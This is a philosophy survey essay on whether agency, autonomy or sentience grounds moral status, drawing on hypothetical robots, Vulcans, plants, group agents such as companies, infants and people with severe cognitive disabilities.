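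The disagreement with Delon affects how much reason we have to help Artemis. We generally have more reason to give someone money for food than money to donate to their church, even if they care more about the church. Mogensen concludes that duties to help depend largely on welfare. We should therefore let Artemis pursue her projects, but we have much less reason to help her with them. If achieving her aims is good for her, as Delon would say, we have more reason to help.

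### Could an unconscious Artemis matter?

The description of Artemis's abilities doesn't mention consciousness. If she has no conscious experience, she is more like the zombies that Véliz and Semler discuss than like a Vulcan. Many people who think it is wrong to kill a Vulcan will doubt that we can wrong a zombie.

Mogensen leaves this question open but considers whether an autonomous being would have to be conscious. According to one group of scientific theories, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once. An autonomous being may need information to be available in this way to take all its reasons into account. If these theories are right, an unconscious Artemis may be impossible.

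Another argument is about evidence. A woman who looks out of the window and sees snow has a reason to believe it has snowed, and how the scene looks to her seems to be part of that reason. People with blindsight can often guess correctly what is in part of their visual field without any experience of seeing it. At first, they don't seem to have the same reason to believe their guesses. If perception gives us reasons only through experience, an unconscious Artemis would have no good evidence about her surroundings, and so would not be autonomous.

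This argument is less convincing when we consider what happens over time. Someone with blindsight who learned that her guesses were nearly always right would have good reason to trust them, and an unconscious machine might have similar reasons to trust its camera. Mogensen acknowledges that some theories of knowledge emphasize reliability instead of experience, but thinks we can still ask whether the believer is rational in a sense that requires consciousness.

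One could also say that an unconscious Artemis would be autonomous but that autonomy matters only in conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this resembles a prejudice, since it treats the same interference as wrong when done to a conscious being and harmless when done to an unconscious one. But this is a prejudice only if consciousness is irrelevant to whether interference matters, which is the point in dispute.

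### Can anything matter to a being that feels nothing?

DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, argue that all and only sentient beings have moral status. The "only" part of their argument is:

- Only beings with interests have moral status.
- A being has interests only if things can go better or worse from its own point of view.
- Only a being with pleasant or unpleasant experiences has such a point of view.
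- So only sentient beings have moral status.

DeGrazia and Millum think that wanting something involves a tendency to feel pleased if one gets it and frustrated if one doesn't, so a being without feelings can't want anything. A car needs gasoline and a plant needs water, but neither cares whether it gets what it needs. DeGrazia and Millum would say that an unfeeling robot likewise doesn't care whether it achieves its goals.

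This directly answers the argument that intentional agents have welfare because they have desires. But a Vulcan can still make plans, and whether or not we call its aims "desires", we can ask if thwarting them is bad for the Vulcan. Mogensen agrees with DeGrazia and Millum that it isn't. They disagree about whether we can wrong a being without harming its interests. If we can't, killing a Vulcan doesn't wrong it.

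That is hard to accept, but our reactions to Vulcans may be unreliable. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, doubts the thought experiment because it asks us to imagine beings who are about as complex as people and behave fairly normally, but lack part of ordinary experience. If we picture a Vulcan asking us not to kill it, we may struggle not to imagine that it is afraid.

Godfrey-Smith also argues that agency is more widespread than sentience. When researchers played a recording of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers made their nectar sweeter within three minutes, which probably helps them attract pollinators. Godfrey-Smith thinks the plant is seeking its own good, although it probably feels nothing. This creates a problem for the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum, who base our duties to animals on the animals' choices and striving, but limit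 those duties to sentient animals. If a being matters because it pursues its own good, it isn't obvious why the pursuit must involve feelings.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that agency doesn't matter morally without sentience, though it matters a great deal in complex sentient beings such as people. He holds that although sentience is something we discover, we decide where to draw the boundary of moral concern, and can do so more or less reasonably. He argues that our concern for people's choices developed in human social life, and that the agency of plants and very simple animals is so different that we have little reason to extend this concern to them.

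This reason works well for the primrose but less well for Artemis, who could make promises, argue about what is fair and object to how we treat her. If concern for choices belongs to social life, her ability to take part in social life is a reason to include her. Someone who excludes her because she has no feelings needs a separate argument for requiring feelings.

### From bacteria to degrees of status

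If agency in the least demanding sense were sufficient for moral status, a robot vacuum cleaner would have moral status under the functional definition, and a bacterium would have it under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Brushing your teeth would then wrong a huge number of bacteria. Some people might accept that bacteria have moral status but say that they matter very little. Most will think that such simple agency is not sufficient.

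Biologists can still call bacteria agents without implying that bacteria have moral status, as long as we say which kind of agency gives a being that status. Long and colleagues restrict their argument to robust agency. Mogensen's is narrower still, because it requires autonomy.

If agency comes in degrees, moral status might too, but DeGrazia and Millum disagree. They argue that if a monkey had higher status than a turtle because its mind is more complex, people with more complex minds should have higher status than other people, which most of us reject. One could reply that everyone above a threshold has equal status, as in Rawls's idea of a range property. DeGrazia and Millum answer that we would need to explain why differences matter so much at the threshold and not at all above it.

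Philosophers who reject degrees of moral status hold that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. The same amount of pain matters as much in a cat as in a person. But keeping a person in one house usually does more harm than keeping a cat there, because the person has more plans that depend on going out. On this view, differences in agency can affect what we owe a being without giving it a higher or lower status.

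DeGrazia and Millum also think that people who see their lives as a continuing story have rights that protect their plans. If a country forced Abe, a retired rower who has just become a father, to leave home and train for the Olympics, it would in their view violate his rights, even if millions of fans benefited. So although they deny that agency determines who has moral status, they think some of the capacities it involves are important in determining who has rights.

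Godfrey-Smith also allows for degrees of moral concern, but bases them on sentience rather than agency. If sentience is graded, beings that are more clearly sentient may have interests more worthy of consideration, and a line between zero and full concern would be hard to defend.

### What we can owe a company

Lovett and Riedener (2021) observe in *Group Agents and Moral Status* that we seem to owe organizations some things but not others. We can owe it to a company to keep a promise, and we can owe a charity gratitude. But if Goldman Sachs complained that it had no right to vote, we wouldn't think that anyone had wronged it. Organizations don't have a right to life either.

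Lovett and Riedener argue that we must treat organizations in some ways as if they had moral status, to respect people's interest in taking part in successful group agency. Their view combines an approach based on agency with one based on the members. It would be hard to explain why we can deny a company the rights that people have if being an agent were enough for people's moral status, or how we can owe the company something if only its members mattered.

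*The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) argues that only individual humans have rights and duties, even if the best social science treats organizations as persons. According to *The normative standing of group agents* (2012), List and Pettit think we should give group agents legal rights, but more limited ones than individuals have. Legal rights can exist simply because they are useful to people, so giving them to a company needn't mean that it matters for its own sake.

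Overlapping membership gives us another reason to limit the moral claims of groups. Ten people can form 1,013 groups of at least two members (2¹⁰ possible selections, minus the ten individuals and the empty selection). Suppose each group became an agent by adopting a decision procedure and pursuing goals of its own. If each group agent counted as much as a person, the groups formed by these ten people could outweigh a town of 1,000.

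Companies could also be a problem for Mogensen's argument. A well-run company might gather evidence, judge what is worth doing and revise its aims, although it has no feelings of its own. If that made it autonomous, and if autonomous beings deserved respect even without consciousness, we would owe the company respect for its own sake. Requiring consciousness would avoid this result but would also exclude an unconscious Artemis.

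On relational accounts, agency varies from one collective to another, so any moral status based on it would vary too. A technician would matter less at a company where everyone ignored her, and a castaway whose life affected nobody might not matter at all. This seems mistaken, since ignoring someone can wrong them. DeGrazia and Millum add that moral status gives everyone a reason to treat a being well, so it must depend on what the being is like and not on its relationships.

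### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Newborns can't assess reasons or reflect on their desires, yet they clearly have moral status, so rational and reflective agency can't be necessary for it. Johnson (2021), in *Shifting the Moral Burden*, points out that requiring moral agency would exclude infants and some people with cognitive disabilities. DeGrazia and Millum discuss Fred, whose severe disability will always prevent him from understanding his life as a story or making long-term plans.

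Defenders of a demanding requirement could say that infants count because they have the potential to meet it. But an embryo has this potential too, and Fred doesn't. DeGrazia and Millum also note that a seed doesn't have leaves just because it could become an apple tree.

Carl Cohen says instead that Fred belongs to a kind of being whose members typically can make moral judgments. But Fred also belongs to other kinds, such as mammals and primates, and DeGrazia and Millum see no good reason to single out his species. Mary Anne Warren appeals to Fred's relationships with other people, who may love and protect him. But if people stopped caring about him, he would lose status when he most needed protection.

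A less demanding requirement works better. According to Wilcox, a baby who feels hungry has a desire and is therefore an agent, and so is Fred if he can feel pleasure or pain. Wilcox also thinks adults who can't fully understand the consequences of their actions have a limited claim to make their own choices, perhaps as long as they don't seriously harm themselves. This depends only on the claim that sentient beings are agents, which is the more plausible half of Wilcox's argument.

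Delon and Mogensen can say that infants and Fred have moral status because they are sentient, which is consistent with the claim that agency is also sufficient for moral status. But if autonomy gives people additional protection against being killed or used for others' benefit, Mogensen needs another explanation of why we shouldn't use Fred in a dangerous medical experiment. DeGrazia and Millum face a similar problem because they base rights on having a life story. They appeal to separate reasons for extending rights to some other humans.

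Requiring sentience also excludes some humans, such as infants born without the parts of the brain that consciousness is thought to need. Johnson objects more generally to making beings pass a test before they count, because the people judging them can be wrong. Until a few decades ago, many doctors assumed premature babies were too undeveloped to feel pain, and some babies suffered serious harm from surgery without pain relief.

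Johnson proposes that we start with the responsibilities of moral agents instead of the capacities of those they affect. This puts the burden on those with the power to do harm. But moral agents still need to know whom they owe these responsibilities to. Johnson discusses only humans and other animals, so the proposal doesn't settle whether we could owe anything to Artemis if she were a robot.
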